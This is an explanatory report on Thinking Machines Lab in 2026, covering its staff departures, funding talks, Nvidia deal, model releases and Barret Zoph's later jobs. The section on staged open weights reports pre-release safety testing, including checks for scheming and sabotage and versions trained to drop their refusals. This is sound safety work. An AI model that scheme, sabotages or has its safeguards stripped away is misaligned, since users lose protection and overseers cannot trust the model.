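The absence of a lawsuit slightly weakens the allegation about confidential information, since a company with clear proof that a rival had its secrets would have a strong reason to sue. But litigation is slow and expensive, and would have exposed a young company's internal affairs while it was looking for investors. Employment disputes also often go to private arbitration or end in confidential settlements.

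Zoph's decision not to sue, if he has made one, is just as hard to interpret. To win a defamation case, he would have to show that someone made a false statement of fact about him, and the defendants could demand his messages with OpenAI and Meta to prove the statement true. California law also gives employers some protection for what they tell staff about matters of shared concern, unless they act with malice. He generally has one year from publication to sue, so the deadline for anything said or published on 14 January 2026 is mid-January 2027. Thinking Machines has three years to bring a trade secret claim, starting when it discovers, or should have discovered, any theft.

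## Further resignations and the predictions of collapse

Two more researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, were reportedly leaving Thinking Machines by Thursday 15 January, the day after Zoph's dismissal. Kahn and Goldman reported that Guy was going to OpenAI. They did not say where O'Connell was going, and they quoted neither researcher on why they were leaving.

These two bring the week's departures to five, the number The Information counted and most reports give. The Decoder, relaying The Information's reporting, says four of the five went to OpenAI. Zoph, Metz, Schoenholz and Guy make four, so O'Connell was presumably the fifth, and had either gone elsewhere or not yet said where he was going. Sources reported on 15 January that "at least a couple" of other employees had resigned after the all-hands meeting, probably meaning Guy and O'Connell.

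The New York Times gave a larger number. According to the newsletter Last Week in AI, the Times reported that about nine employees, besides the first three, had left for OpenAI or received offers from Meta. Accounts of the article disagree about whether the offers came from Meta or OpenAI. The figure includes both people who had left and people who could still decline, as Meta's targets at the company had done in the summer of 2025. If Guy and O'Connell are among the nine, about seven others were still deciding or had left without being named in any report. Sources described the talks with OpenAI as fluid and did not know how many people would leave.

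The Times put the company's staff at roughly 100, so five departures would be about 5 percent of the workforce, and the total would be about 12 percent if all nine of the others left. Most commentary focused instead on the loss of half of the six co-founders, counting Tulloch. Siegler joked that investors might want half off their investments. The staff percentage understates the damage, because senior researchers recruit other people and know how a lab's training systems work together. But "half" overstates what happened in January, since Tulloch had left three months earlier and the company had hired Chintala in the meantime.

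### The dispute over what to build

The three men who met Murati on 12 January were unhappy with the company's direction, and the Wall Street Journal reported that they wanted more decision-making power for Zoph. According to Last Week in AI's summary of the Times article, they asked Murati to hand technical decisions to Zoph, threatened to leave if nothing changed, and urged her to sell the company, which she preferred to keep independent.

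On this account, the two disagreements were about who should run the technical work and whether the company should continue alone. The two proposals are hard to reconcile, because a buyer such as Meta would have brought its own executives and plans, and a sale could have left Zoph with less authority than he had. The three may have seen the proposals as alternatives, either one better than carrying on as before. The newsletter's wording is not very reliable, however, because it is a secondhand summary that wrongly calls Schoenholz a co-founder.

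Other people shared the discontent about products. Those who told Sources that the company lacked a clear strategy meant its business as well as its products, and they did not present this as Zoph's personal grievance. The former OpenAI researcher who spoke to Kahn and Goldman, and who was in contact with several employees, described frustration over a "lack of clarity" about the company's plans for products.

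The same researcher also gave the best evidence that these frustrations mattered little by January, saying that the issues "have been resolved more recently" and that the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise". The researcher said OpenAI was luring some people back with "insane packages". Kahn and Goldman concluded that it was unclear how much the product frustrations had contributed.

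If the company had resolved the problem, it is odd that its chief technology officer and two senior colleagues were still complaining about it. One possible explanation is that Murati had settled on a plan. The Decoder reports that the company intended to release a consumer voice assistant and its own models later in 2026. Such a plan would have ended the uncertainty for most of the staff without satisfying colleagues who wanted a different plan or wanted Zoph to choose it. No source makes this connection, though, and the researcher's information may have been out of date, since the researcher had left OpenAI and had never been reported to work at Thinking Machines.

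The reports describe complaints about slow releases and a vague strategy, but not which products Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz would have built instead. Neither Guy nor O'Connell has publicly connected their exit to the dispute. The evidence therefore points to wider frustration inside the company, but not to an organised faction with a rival plan.

Computing power also limited the choices. Kahn and Goldman point out that a neolab can use most of its processors for research because it has few customers to serve. OpenAI and its established rivals have to divide theirs between research, training new models and answering users' requests. But Nvidia gives the established companies priority because they buy so many chips, and Google makes its own. Kahn and Goldman suggest that younger labs may struggle to get enough processors, but they give no evidence that Thinking Machines had run short. Training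 its own large models would take far more computing power than Tinker required, and therefore more money.

### The $50 billion round

Murati had been trying to raise that money since at least late 2025. *AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar* (Renbarger and Weber, 2026) put the target at $4 billion to $5 billion, at a valuation of up to $50 billion. Siegler had also seen reports of a $60 billion valuation.

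The funding round had made little progress by mid-January. Kahn and Goldman write that Bloomberg had reported discussions late in 2025, but people close to the company told Sources that it had been struggling to raise the money for a couple of months. Last Week in AI's summary of the Times article says the company had failed to secure funding at the price it wanted. None of these reports names an investor who had agreed to lead the round. The company's difficulty raising money began before the January resignations, so the resignations can't have caused it, though they probably made it worse.

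Some articles call the proposed increase in value fourfold and others fivefold. The difference comes from the two valuations of the July 2025 seed round, $12 billion with the new cash and $10 billion without it:

$50 billion ÷ $12 billion ≈ 4.2

$50 billion ÷ $10 billion = 5

The first figure is the better guide to what shareholders stood to gain. The seed investors paid a price per share that valued all the shares, including their new ones, at $12 billion. If the next investors valued those shares at $50 billion before adding money, each share would be worth about 4.2 times as much, and the seed investors' $2 billion stake about $8.3 billion on paper. If the $50 billion included $5 billion of new cash, the existing shares would be worth $45 billion, or 3.75 times the July price, so "fourfold" is roughly right in both cases.

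Sources compares the $50 billion valuation with the earlier $10 billion, which makes the increase "fivefold". The $10 billion excludes the $2 billion raised in July, although the company had that money when it began looking for more. The Decoder's "more than five times" is slightly too high even against $10 billion, unless the new valuation went above $50 billion, as The Information suggested it might.

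Because Thinking Machines had one product and no known profits, investors had to base its value on what its people might produce. A price of $50 billion came to about $500 million for each of its roughly 100 employees, though most of the total presumably reflected a small number of senior researchers. Renbarger and Weber wrote that they could not tell whether a few people's skills now made up much more of a company's worth or such prices were a symptom of a bubble.

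With the departures, the company lost the researchers' skills, and outsiders learned something about what insiders thought of its prospects. A co-founder who expects his shares to quadruple in value within months has a strong reason to stay. Renbarger and Weber thought that Zoph and Metz might have preferred OpenAI's more dependable pay, "the bird in hand", and that such a choice could be a sign of a bubble.

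That inference is weaker than it looks, because neither OpenAI's offers nor the three men's share terms are public. Under a common schedule, employees receive no shares until they have worked for a year. On those terms, anyone who started when the company launched in February 2025 would have been about a month short of owning any. Founders often negotiate better terms, and a new employer can compensate people for what they give up. Metz might have believed in the $50 billion valuation and still found OpenAI's offer better. Investors can infer less from Zoph's departure because Murati dismissed him, although Simo wrote in her memo to OpenAI's staff that he had told Murati two days earlier that he was considering leaving.

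Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) offers a broader explanation of why shares did not keep founders from leaving that year. It argues that many founders are researchers more than entrepreneurs, and that starting an AI company had become easy enough that they had not put in the years of work that might make them want to see it through. Shares that an employee loses by leaving, often called golden handcuffs, work badly when almost every AI start-up looks as if it might make its staff rich, because a researcher who gives up shares in one can expect a similar stake in the next.

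Andreessen Horowitz led the seed round at Thinking Machines and was also a major backer of OpenAI. Renbarger and Weber described such firms as funding both sides of a bidding war over the same people. When researchers moved, a firm invested in both companies could offset a loss on one with a gain on the other, a protection that investors with shares only in Thinking Machines did not have.

The investors said little in public that week. The Decoder quotes, without details, The Information's report that some were "rattled", and several had told Stephanie Palazzolo that the news surprised them. She argued in The Information that the departures were not ideal for a company "that has yet to prove why it deserves an expensive valuation". Existing shareholders had reason to keep any stronger doubts private, because a public complaint could have lowered the price new investors would pay.

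New investors also had other places to put their money. Last Week in AI reported in the same issue that Anthropic was raising $25 billion or more at a valuation of $350 billion, and that Humans&, a start-up founded by former staff of Anthropic, xAI and Google, had raised a $480 million seed round at a valuation of $4.48 billion. Investors were evidently still willing to fund a new team of researchers that January, but the Humans& valuation was less than a tenth of the one Murati wanted.

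### "Imploding" and other forecasts

The word "imploding" can't be traced to any named commentator, though it would be a natural summary of the week's headlines. Siegler, Sources, Kahn and Goldman, and Renbarger and Weber all wrote about the departures without using the word, and none of them predicted outright that the company would close. They mostly made forecasts about its funding, its independence and its ability to keep staff.

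The harshest language was in the headlines. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Is Tearing Apart His Former Colleague's Startup* came closest to announcing a collapse, but the article itself is milder. It reports the three hires, the likelihood of more, and the surprising loss of half the co-founders within a year. It doesn't show that Altman set out to destroy the company or that the company was about to fail. The Information used "exodus" in a headline, a strong word for five people out of roughly 100, but claimed only that the departures would test investors' appetite for a $50 billion valuation.

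Siegler made the most definite prediction. He guessed that Thinking Machines would either announce a new funding round soon, to counter what he called an "extremely problematic narrative", or that its team would get "hackquired". In such a deal, a large company hires a start-up's leaders and researchers, and often licenses its technology, without buying the company. The start-up may continue to exist legally but with few of its staff. Siegler named Meta and Apple as companies that might be interested.

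He reasoned that researchers become easier to recruit when they think their lab is failing, and that each further exit makes investors more cautious. A quick funding round or a sale of the team would end this cycle. He did not account for the possibility that the company, which had raised $2 billion only six months before, would do neither for some time. Murati had also already turned down one approach from Meta, and under the reported voting terms her directors could not make her accept another.

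Kahn and Goldman argued that neolabs in general would struggle against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they had less cash for salaries, riskier shares, poorer access to chips and no clear business. Their other example was Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, which had lost Daniel Gross to Meta and had not released a model.

That example can support the opposite conclusion. Siegler noted that Safe Superintelligence was valued at $32 billion without any product on the market, and it had survived losing a co-founder who was also its chief executive. Investors evidently trusted its remaining leader enough to wait. Siegler conceded, half-jokingly, that Sutskever might be all such a company needs. It was uncertain whether investors would feel the same about Murati, and The Decoder thought the departures had raised questions about their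 confidence in her leadership.

Sources compared the week with November 2023, when OpenAI's board removed Altman and nearly the whole company threatened to quit unless he returned. They meant to show how much an AI company depends on its staff, but the revolt at Thinking Machines was more limited. Most employees stayed after the chief executive fired Zoph, and the available reports describe no mass threat to resign over his firing and no campaign to reinstate him.

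Zvi Mowshowitz, a well-known AI commentator, listed the three moves and Chintala's promotion in *AI #151*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, then wrote that the "really important departure" was Jerry Tworek's from OpenAI. Tworek had announced on 5 January that he was leaving to explore research that was hard to do there. Researchers were also leaving OpenAI that month, then, for the kind of reason that had helped Murati recruit from it a year earlier.

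### What the company still had

Even without the new round, Thinking Machines was unlikely to run out of money soon. It had raised a $2 billion seed round in July 2025, and people close to it said it had not been training a foundation model, which is the most expensive thing an AI lab does. Its spending is not public, but if 100 employees each cost $1 million a year in cash, they would cost $100 million a year, or 5 percent of the seed round. At a total cost of $500 million a year, including computing, the $2 billion would last four years.

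Thinking Machines would spend its money much faster if it tried to train models that could compete with OpenAI's, or to match the pay that OpenAI and Meta were offering. It could survive for years as a small research company on the cash it had, but it probably needed a large new round to become the kind of company its investors had backed.

Tinker was another reason to doubt a sudden collapse. It was already in use, and it fine-tuned open-weight models from other developers, so Thinking Machines could keep improving it without first finishing a large model of its own. Tinker was weaker evidence that the company was worth $50 billion. Kahn and Goldman described it as a tightly controlled test release and saw no indication of when the company would start earning revenue.

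Roughly nine in ten employees remained at the end of the week, even by the Times' wider count. They included Schulman, who had co-founded OpenAI, and Weng, who stayed until the summer, when she announced she was leaving because the role was affecting her health, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Enough staff remained to continue the work that led to the company's first AI model, released in July 2026, as Ghaffary (2026) reported in *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*.

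## Thinking Machines Lab during the rest of 2026

Thinking Machines released four AI models between July and November 2026, after previewing another system in May. It also arranged a very large supply of chips from Nvidia. But it lost a fourth co-founder, and in early December there was still no sign that it had completed the large funding round Murati had been seeking since 2025.

### A gigawatt of Nvidia's chips

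On 10 March, eight weeks after the resignations, Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced a multi-year partnership with Nvidia. The two companies plan to deploy at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, Nvidia's next generation of AI hardware, starting early in 2027. They will also work together on systems for training and running models. Nvidia made what Thinking Machines Lab called "a significant investment" in the company, but neither company gave the amount.

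AI companies often measure computing capacity by the electricity it uses, because power and cooling limit how many chips a site can hold. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Equipping a one-gigawatt site usually costs tens of billions of dollars, many times the $2 billion seed round, so Thinking Machines can't have planned to pay for one with the money it already had.

Kahn and Goldman had suggested in January that young labs would struggle to get enough processors because Nvidia favours its biggest customers. The partnership is good evidence against that in Thinking Machines' case, although the new machines would not arrive until a year after the resignations. Nvidia's investment is weaker evidence of what Thinking Machines was worth, because some of the money would probably return to Nvidia as payment for chips. That gave Nvidia a reason to invest that an ordinary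 venture firm would not have.

### Interaction models

The first new system was a voice and video assistant that doesn't take turns in conversation. The company published a research preview on 11 May, and Murati showed the technology again in June at the public appearance that Dina covered.

Most voice assistants use a separate program, usually a voice-activity detector, to detect when the user pauses. The model then receives everything the user said and generates a reply, and it takes in nothing new until it finishes or the user interrupts. Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* compares this to resolving a crucial disagreement by email instead of in person.

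An interaction model works in steps of 200 milliseconds, which the company calls micro-turns. At each step, it adds the latest 200 milliseconds of sound, video and text to the record of the conversation and generates the next 200 milliseconds of its own output, which may be silence. More sound and video arrive while the user is hearing that output, so input and output seem simultaneous to the user, although the model processes them as alternating slices of a single sequence. The model can therefore start or stop talking at any step, without a separate program to determine whose turn it is.

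This lets an interaction model handle requests that a turn-taking assistant can't. If a user asks for a count of their push-ups, a turn-taking assistant might agree and then stay silent, because its detector is waiting for speech. An interaction model keeps receiving the video, so it can count each one aloud. It can also translate while the user is still speaking, or correct a mispronounced word as soon as the user says it.

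Replying this quickly leaves little time for reasoning, so the company added a second model that works in the background. When a question needs a web search or a long chain of reasoning, the interaction model passes the whole conversation to the background model and keeps talking. It adds the results to the conversation as they arrive.

The preview system, TML-Interaction-Small, did best on tests of timing. It took 0.40 seconds to reply, compared with 0.57 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and 1.18 for OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2.0, both on their lowest thinking settings. On FD-bench v1.5, which tests how a system handles interruptions, background speech and users who turn to talk to someone else, it scored 77.8, compared with 54.3 for the best competitor.

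Its results on tests of intelligence were more mixed. It scored 43.4 on Audio MultiChallenge, which tests reasoning and instruction-following in spoken conversations. That beat every listed competitor that answered without extended thinking, but GPT-realtime-2.0 scored 48.5 on its highest thinking setting. It answered 54.0 percent of questions about live video correctly, compared with 59.0 percent for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Omni.

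The blogger Goedecke called the basic idea unoriginal because systems such as Moshi and PersonaPlex could already listen and speak at the same time. Thinking Machines cites both and describes them as smaller models built for speed more than intelligence. It also credits earlier work for the idea of a background model. Goedecke is right that the technique wasn't new, and the main advance was making it work with video and in a much larger model.

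The company acknowledged that very long sessions are difficult because sound and video accumulate quickly, at 3,000 slices of input in ten minutes. It also said that a poor internet connection makes the experience much worse and that its larger models were still too slow to use this way. *Built-In Conversational Interactivity*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the system as still being tested, with a release expected later in 2026. In late 2025, The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars* described the company as working on a consumer product, possibly based on voice, and the system looks suitable for one.

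### Inkling

On 15 July, the company released Inkling, its first AI model for general use. It published the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify the model, including commercially. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), the model has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active at a time, and was initially trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. A token is a small unit of data, such as part of a word.

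Inkling is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain a large set of small networks, called experts, and a routing mechanism chooses a few of them for each token. The model therefore uses only about 4 percent of its parameters at each step and needs much less computation than a conventional model of the same size. But the computer still has to hold all the parameters in memory, and at 16 bits each they take up almost 2 terabytes. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* also lists a compressed 4-bit version, which would need roughly a quarter of that, still far more than a laptop has.

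The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka placed Inkling in the same size class as two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.2, but noted some less common design choices. For example, Inkling learns how much weight to give to the distance between tokens, whereas most current models track word order with rotary position embedding.

The company said Inkling was "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed." On Design Arena, where people compare web apps without knowing which model built them, Inkling scored 1257, level with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6. The leader, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 1333, and the best open-weight model, GLM 5.2, scored 1275. If these scores work like chess ratings, people would prefer Claude Sonnet 5's app to Inkling's about 61 percent of the time, which is a clear gap, though a small one for a company's first model.

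Thinking Machines wanted customers to adapt Inkling through its fine-tuning service, Tinker. In one demonstration, the company told Inkling to fine-tune itself never to use the letter "e". Inkling wrote the training data and a test, ran the job on Tinker and loaded the new version of itself. Ghaffary (2026) reported that the company did not plan to make money directly from Inkling and expected its revenue to come from Tinker, whose customers included the investment firm Bridgewater. Giving the model away fits that plan because any developer who wants to customise it might pay to use Tinker.

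The company trained Inkling from scratch. In the final phase, however, it used data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). This is a common way to teach a new model useful behaviour cheaply.

The software developer Willison (2026) criticised the model's documentation in *Inkling*. The model card, which describes a model's abilities and risks, was much shorter than Willison had come to expect from American labs, and the document on training data contained "almost nothing of interest". Thinking Machines had complained at its launch that too few people understood how advanced systems work. Outsiders can study Inkling's weights, but the company told them little about its training data.

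A smaller version, Inkling-Small, followed on 30 July. It has 276 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) describes its performance as comparable to Inkling's. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, scored Inkling-Small 40 and Inkling 41 on its general index (*Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling*, 2026).

Inkling-Small is exactly the same size as the interaction model from May, so the company may have built both on the same base. The company had also trained the interaction model from scratch. People close to the company told Sources in January that it had not been training a foundation model. Either it started soon afterwards and worked quickly, or those people did not know about work already under way.

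### Opening the weights in stages

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published after the two Inkling releases, proposed widening access to future models in stages. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back, monitor how people use them or stop anyone from training away the model's refusals.

At first, a limited group could send requests to the model on the company's servers. This would give people who defend computer systems time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers could use the same model. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune it, and vetted safety researchers could examine its internal workings. The public would get monitored access before anyone could download the weights. The company would move to each new stage only if the evidence supported it, and some models might never reach the final stage.

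Tinker is a middle stage in this plan. Customers can change a model's behaviour with their own data, but the company keeps the weights and can cut off anyone who misuses the model. Thinking Machines argues that this offers most of the benefits of openness with less risk. It also has a commercial reason to favour this stage, because it sells the service.

Before releasing Inkling and Inkling-Small, the company's staff had checked them for dangerous knowledge and compliance with harmful requests, using text, images and audio in 17 languages. Four outside organisations then tested for different risks: Scale AI for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research for behaviour such as scheming and sabotage. Finally, the company trained versions of the models to comply with harmful requests, to see what an attacker could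 do with the safeguards removed. Even these versions gave no new help with weapons or cyberattacks compared with existing open-weight models.

The company concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed. That is a sensible test for a model behind the frontier, but if every developer releases models that are only slightly more dangerous than those already available, the total risk can grow a great deal without any single release failing the test. Thinking Machines accepted that its approach would have to change as its models improved, but it had not yet decided what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or what would make it stop.

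### The second generation

The company applied the plan on 5 November, when it released Inkling 2 Small through Tinker with closed weights. According to *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), it intended to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing. A week is enough time to finish a set of tests, but it gives defenders little time to prepare, and giving them that time was one of the main reasons for releasing models in stages.

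| Model | Date in 2026 | Total parameters | Active parameters | Access at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TML-Interaction-Small | 11 May | 276 billion | 12 billion | Research preview |
| Inkling | 15 July | 975 billion | 41 billion | Open weights |
| Inkling-Small | 30 July | 276 billion | 12 billion | Open weights |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 594 billion | 17 billion | Tinker only |

Inkling 2 Small scored 31 on a new version of Artificial Analysis' index. That was 18 points ahead of Inkling-Small, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026). Inkling-Small had scored 40 in July, but on an earlier version of the index. Inkling 2 Small matched Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and would be the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China once Thinking Machines released the weights.

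The biggest gains were in tasks that take many steps. The score rose from 5 to 46 percent on AutomationBench-AA and from 5 to 25 percent on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0. The model also became better at leaving questions unanswered when it would have got them wrong. On a test of factual knowledge, it attempted 53 percent of the questions, compared with 77 percent for Inkling-Small, and gave far fewer wrong answers. It answered 34 percent correctly, slightly more than Inkling-Small's 32 percent.

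However, Inkling 2 Small generated about 150,000 tokens per task, four times as many as Inkling-Small, and cost almost six times as much to run. Claude Sonnet 5.5 on its medium setting used about 31,000 tokens per task.

Chinese open-weight models remained ahead on several tests. In the company's own comparison, Inkling 2 Small solved 72.1 percent of the tasks on the coding test DeepSWE, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 77.0 percent. Of 69 problems that involved making code run faster on graphics chips, Inkling 2 Small solved 54.25 on average, compared with 60.5 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 63 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Thinking Machines had become one of the strongest developers of open-weight models outside China within four months of its first release, but it still trailed the leading labs.

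On 20 November, Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop. It runs its middle layers three times for every token, rather than once as an ordinary model does, so it can do more reasoning without needing more memory. According to the lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), the model solved 48.2 percent of the DeepSWE tasks, the most of any open-weight model with fewer than 100 billion parameters.

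### Departures and hiring

Lilian Weng announced in July that she was leaving, citing the role's effect on her health. She has since reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on AI that does some of the research needed to build better AI. The reported move is consistent with the reason she gave, since helping to run a start-up is a different job from doing research at a large company. Weng was the fourth of the six co-founders to leave, after Tulloch, Zoph and Metz.

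In November, Стаценко made a much larger claim in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, an article on the Russian business site RB.RU, reporting that a third of the team had left, some of them for Meta. The figure has no known original source, and it is unclear which headcount it is based on. A third of the 29 people at the launch in February 2025 would be about ten, which is plausible because at least seven people had left by November: Tulloch, the five who went in January, and Weng. Some of those seven may not have been among the original 29, however. A third of the roughly 100 employees in January 2026 would be about 33, and there is much less evidence for that.

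Either number would also leave out new employees. The company had more than tripled its staff in its first 11 months, and it was still advertising for safety team members after the Inkling releases. Without reliable figures for hiring in 2026, the claim that a third had left does not show whether the company shrank, stayed the same size or grew. Even if it had replaced everyone who left, it would have lost much of its experience. The releases suggest that it kept or found enough skilled people to train several large models.

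### The $40 billion talks

In early September, news emerged that investors were discussing a new funding round. The first version of The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* cited one person with knowledge of the talks, who said the company was seeking at least $1 billion at a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion. The Information then revised the amount to between $5 billion and $6 billion. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) pointed out that many other outlets had already repeated the lower figure.

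Accel, which had invested in the seed round, was in talks to lead the new one, and Nvidia would provide about half the money. Amir Efrati of The Information said the details came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had told its own investors about the talks. Andreessen Horowitz had led the seed round, so it was well placed to know, but it also stood to gain if people believed the company was worth $40 billion.

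At the reported minimum price, the company would be worth $45 billion to $46 billion, including the new money. On ordinary terms, the new investors would own 11 to 13 percent of it, and Nvidia's investment in the round would buy about 6 percent. Each existing share would be worth about 3.3 times its July 2025 price.

That was still less than Murati had wanted. In late 2025, she was seeking up to $5 billion at a valuation of at least $50 billion, according to The Decoder. The new minimum of $40 billion was 20 percent lower if the $50 billion excluded the new money, or 11 percent lower if it included $5 billion of new money, since the earlier valuation would then have been $45 billion before the investment. The final valuation could still be higher than the minimum.

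The round does not appear to have closed by early December. On 6 November, Стаценко described the company as still preparing to raise $5 billion at $40 billion. The research firm Sacra, in a profile updated after the release of Inkling 2 Small, listed the company's total funding as $2 billion, the same as after the seed round. This is weak evidence, because the profile apparently doesn't count Nvidia's March investment either. But a completed round of that size would normally be announced, and no final terms are public.

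### How January's forecasts turned out

Thinking Machines Lab was still operating 11 months after the departures, so "imploding" was not literally true. It had far more to show than in January, when Tinker was its only product.

Siegler had predicted that the company would soon either announce a new funding round or let a larger company hire its team. Nvidia's investment in March came closest to a new round, but its amount and valuation weren't published, so it didn't show that investors still believed in the company at a high price, as Siegler thought a new round would. No larger company hired the team as a whole, but OpenAI and Meta hired people individually.

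The Information's narrower forecast, that the departures would test investors' appetite for a $50 billion valuation, was more accurate. Eight months later, investors were discussing a lower price, even though the company had its own models by then. It is hard to say how much of the difference was due to the departures, because the fundraising had been going badly before January and the price of any AI company also depends on how investors feel about the whole industry.

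Kahn and Goldman's doubts about neolabs proved only partly right. Thinking Machines got access to chips more easily than they expected, but it kept losing senior people. It had a clearer business plan than in January, with free models attracting customers to its paid service, Tinker, but it was still unknown whether Tinker earned enough to support a company valued at $40 billion.

In their argument with Murati, the three men who left for OpenAI had reportedly complained that the company was slow to release products. It released its first model six months after they left and three more by the end of November, which shows that it could move quickly without them. Their complaint could still have been right in January, since Murati may have sped up the work partly because of it.

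## What OpenAI gained: Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz after their return

Zoph stayed at OpenAI for about five months and Metz for about seven, less time than either had spent at Thinking Machines. By the end of August 2026, both were moving to competitors, Zoph to Google and Metz to Meta. Schoenholz may still be at OpenAI, but there is almost no public information about him after January.

### A research manager in charge of business sales

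About a week after the three returned, Fidji Simo sent OpenAI's staff a memo putting Zoph in charge of selling AI products to businesses. The Information saw the memo and reported on it, and *OpenAI’s former head of sales is entering VC* (Goldman, 2026) summarised that report.

The appointment was part of a reorganisation in which OpenAI put "general managers" in charge of its products, including ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex, advertising and the enterprise business. In a company organised by function, researchers, engineers and salespeople answer to different executives, so a customer's complaint may pass through several departments before anyone fixes it. A general manager is responsible for one product across those departments. Goldman writes that OpenAI wanted research, product and engineering to respond to each other faster.

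Zoph probably took over leading product and engineering for enterprise customers, although news stories usually described him as running sales. According to the memo, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, gave up that role and kept the company's commercial functions. If Zoph did take it over, he spent more of his time on what OpenAI built for businesses than on negotiating with them.

Other descriptions of Zoph's job vary. According to WinBuzzer's *Barret Zoph Leaves OpenAI Again After Five-Month Return* (2026), it involved contracts, pricing, deployment help and serious customer complaints. Shopifreaks' *Google hires Thinking Machines co-founder Barret Zoph as a VP of research* (2026) describes it as selling Codex to businesses. The January plan treated Codex as a separate product, so either selling it was one part of Zoph's work or his role later changed.

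The work was very different from post-training. A post-training manager who finds that a model ignores parts of long instructions can change the training examples or the rewards and then test the model again. The head of an enterprise business might hear from a bank that an assistant shows one department's documents to another. That manager has to decide which possible fix is worth paying for: better access controls, a new contract term or a change to the model. Customers judge the result when their contracts come up for renewal, which may be a year later.

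Zoph had some relevant experience from his first period at OpenAI, when he managed the post-training team day to day and helped turn foundation models into products, according to IT之家. A technical background could also help with customers. Aliisa Rosenthal, OpenAI's first head of sales, told Goldman that almost half of a sale consisted of reassuring buyers about how the system worked, what would happen to their data and whether they could trust it. Her team had grown from a couple of sales representatives in 2022 to more than 300 people, and by the time she left it worked in a different building from product and engineering. Putting a researcher in charge of the enterprise business was one way to bring sales closer to those teams.

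### OpenAI's position among business customers

Zoph took over a business that was losing ground to Anthropic. OpenAI's share of business use had nearly halved since 2023, according to Çelebi (2026), in *Barret Zoph to lead OpenAI’s aggressive commercial pivot*. Estimates that the venture firm Menlo Ventures published in December 2025 show a fall of the same size:

| Share of companies' spending on language models | 2023 | 2025 |
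|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |

Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had an interest in the result, and its figures are estimates, not audited sales. They also measure shares of a market that was growing very quickly. OpenAI's revenue from these customers would have fallen only if total spending had grown by less than about 85 percent in two years (50 ÷ 27 ≈ 1.85). Spending almost certainly grew by much more than that, so OpenAI was probably selling far more to businesses than in 2023, while Anthropic grew even faster.

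No published figures show what Zoph himself achieved. Five months is also a short time to judge him, since a large company can take that long to test a product, check its security and sign a contract.

### Zoph's exit in June

Zoph's second period at OpenAI ended on 19 June, according to WinBuzzer. Field (2026) reported in *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months* that OpenAI had confirmed to The Verge that he was leaving, and that he had posted a goodbye message on the company's Slack. He did not immediately reply to Field's request for comment.

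Neither OpenAI nor Zoph publicly explained his exit, and it was unclear who would take over his work. The job was important because, as Field noted, OpenAI had promised to stop pursuing "side quests" and concentrate on sources of revenue such as enterprise and coding before its planned stock-market listing.

Both articles mentioned the January allegations from Thinking Machines. Zoph has denied that misconduct was the reason for his dismissal from Thinking Machines, and there is no public evidence linking the allegations to his departure from OpenAI. WinBuzzer explicitly treated them as background, not as a proven cause.

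Many other senior people left OpenAI around the same time, which makes a cause specific to Zoph less likely. 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, counted at least 11 senior departures between April and mid-July. They included Srinivas Narayanan, the chief technology officer for business applications, and Simo, who stepped down for health reasons. Lightcap had moved to a new joint venture for business customers.

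Turnover in sales continued after Zoph left. Kaylin Voss, vice president of sales for the Americas, resigned after five months, according to The Information's *Key OpenAI Sales Executive Kaylin Voss Resigns*, which cited one person familiar with the matter. Voss's former boss, chief revenue officer Denise Dresser, had left a week earlier after nine months. Both had come from Salesforce and had far more sales experience than Zoph. Since they didn't stay long either, Zoph's short stay is poor evidence that a researcher couldn't do the job.

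### Back to research at Google

In late August, about ten weeks after leaving OpenAI, Zoph joined Google as a research vice president for Gemini, its main family of AI models. The job was much closer to his earlier work. Google spokesperson Thomas Schoenfelder said the company looked forward to Zoph bringing his experience in reinforcement learning and post-training to the Gemini team, according to IT之家.

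Reinforcement learning, which makes a model's more successful attempts more likely, has become a large part of post-training. Zoph had used it differently during his first period at Google, from 2016 to 2022, when he and Quoc Le published a well-known paper in which one neural network proposed designs for others and learned from how well each design performed.

Google clearly needed senior researchers. Three weeks earlier, both co-leads of Gemini had quit on the day Google named a new head for Gemini 4 (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind shakeup*). Le was also leaving, to found the start-up Discovery Loop with Jeff Dean, Oriol Vinyals and Sanjay Ghemawat.

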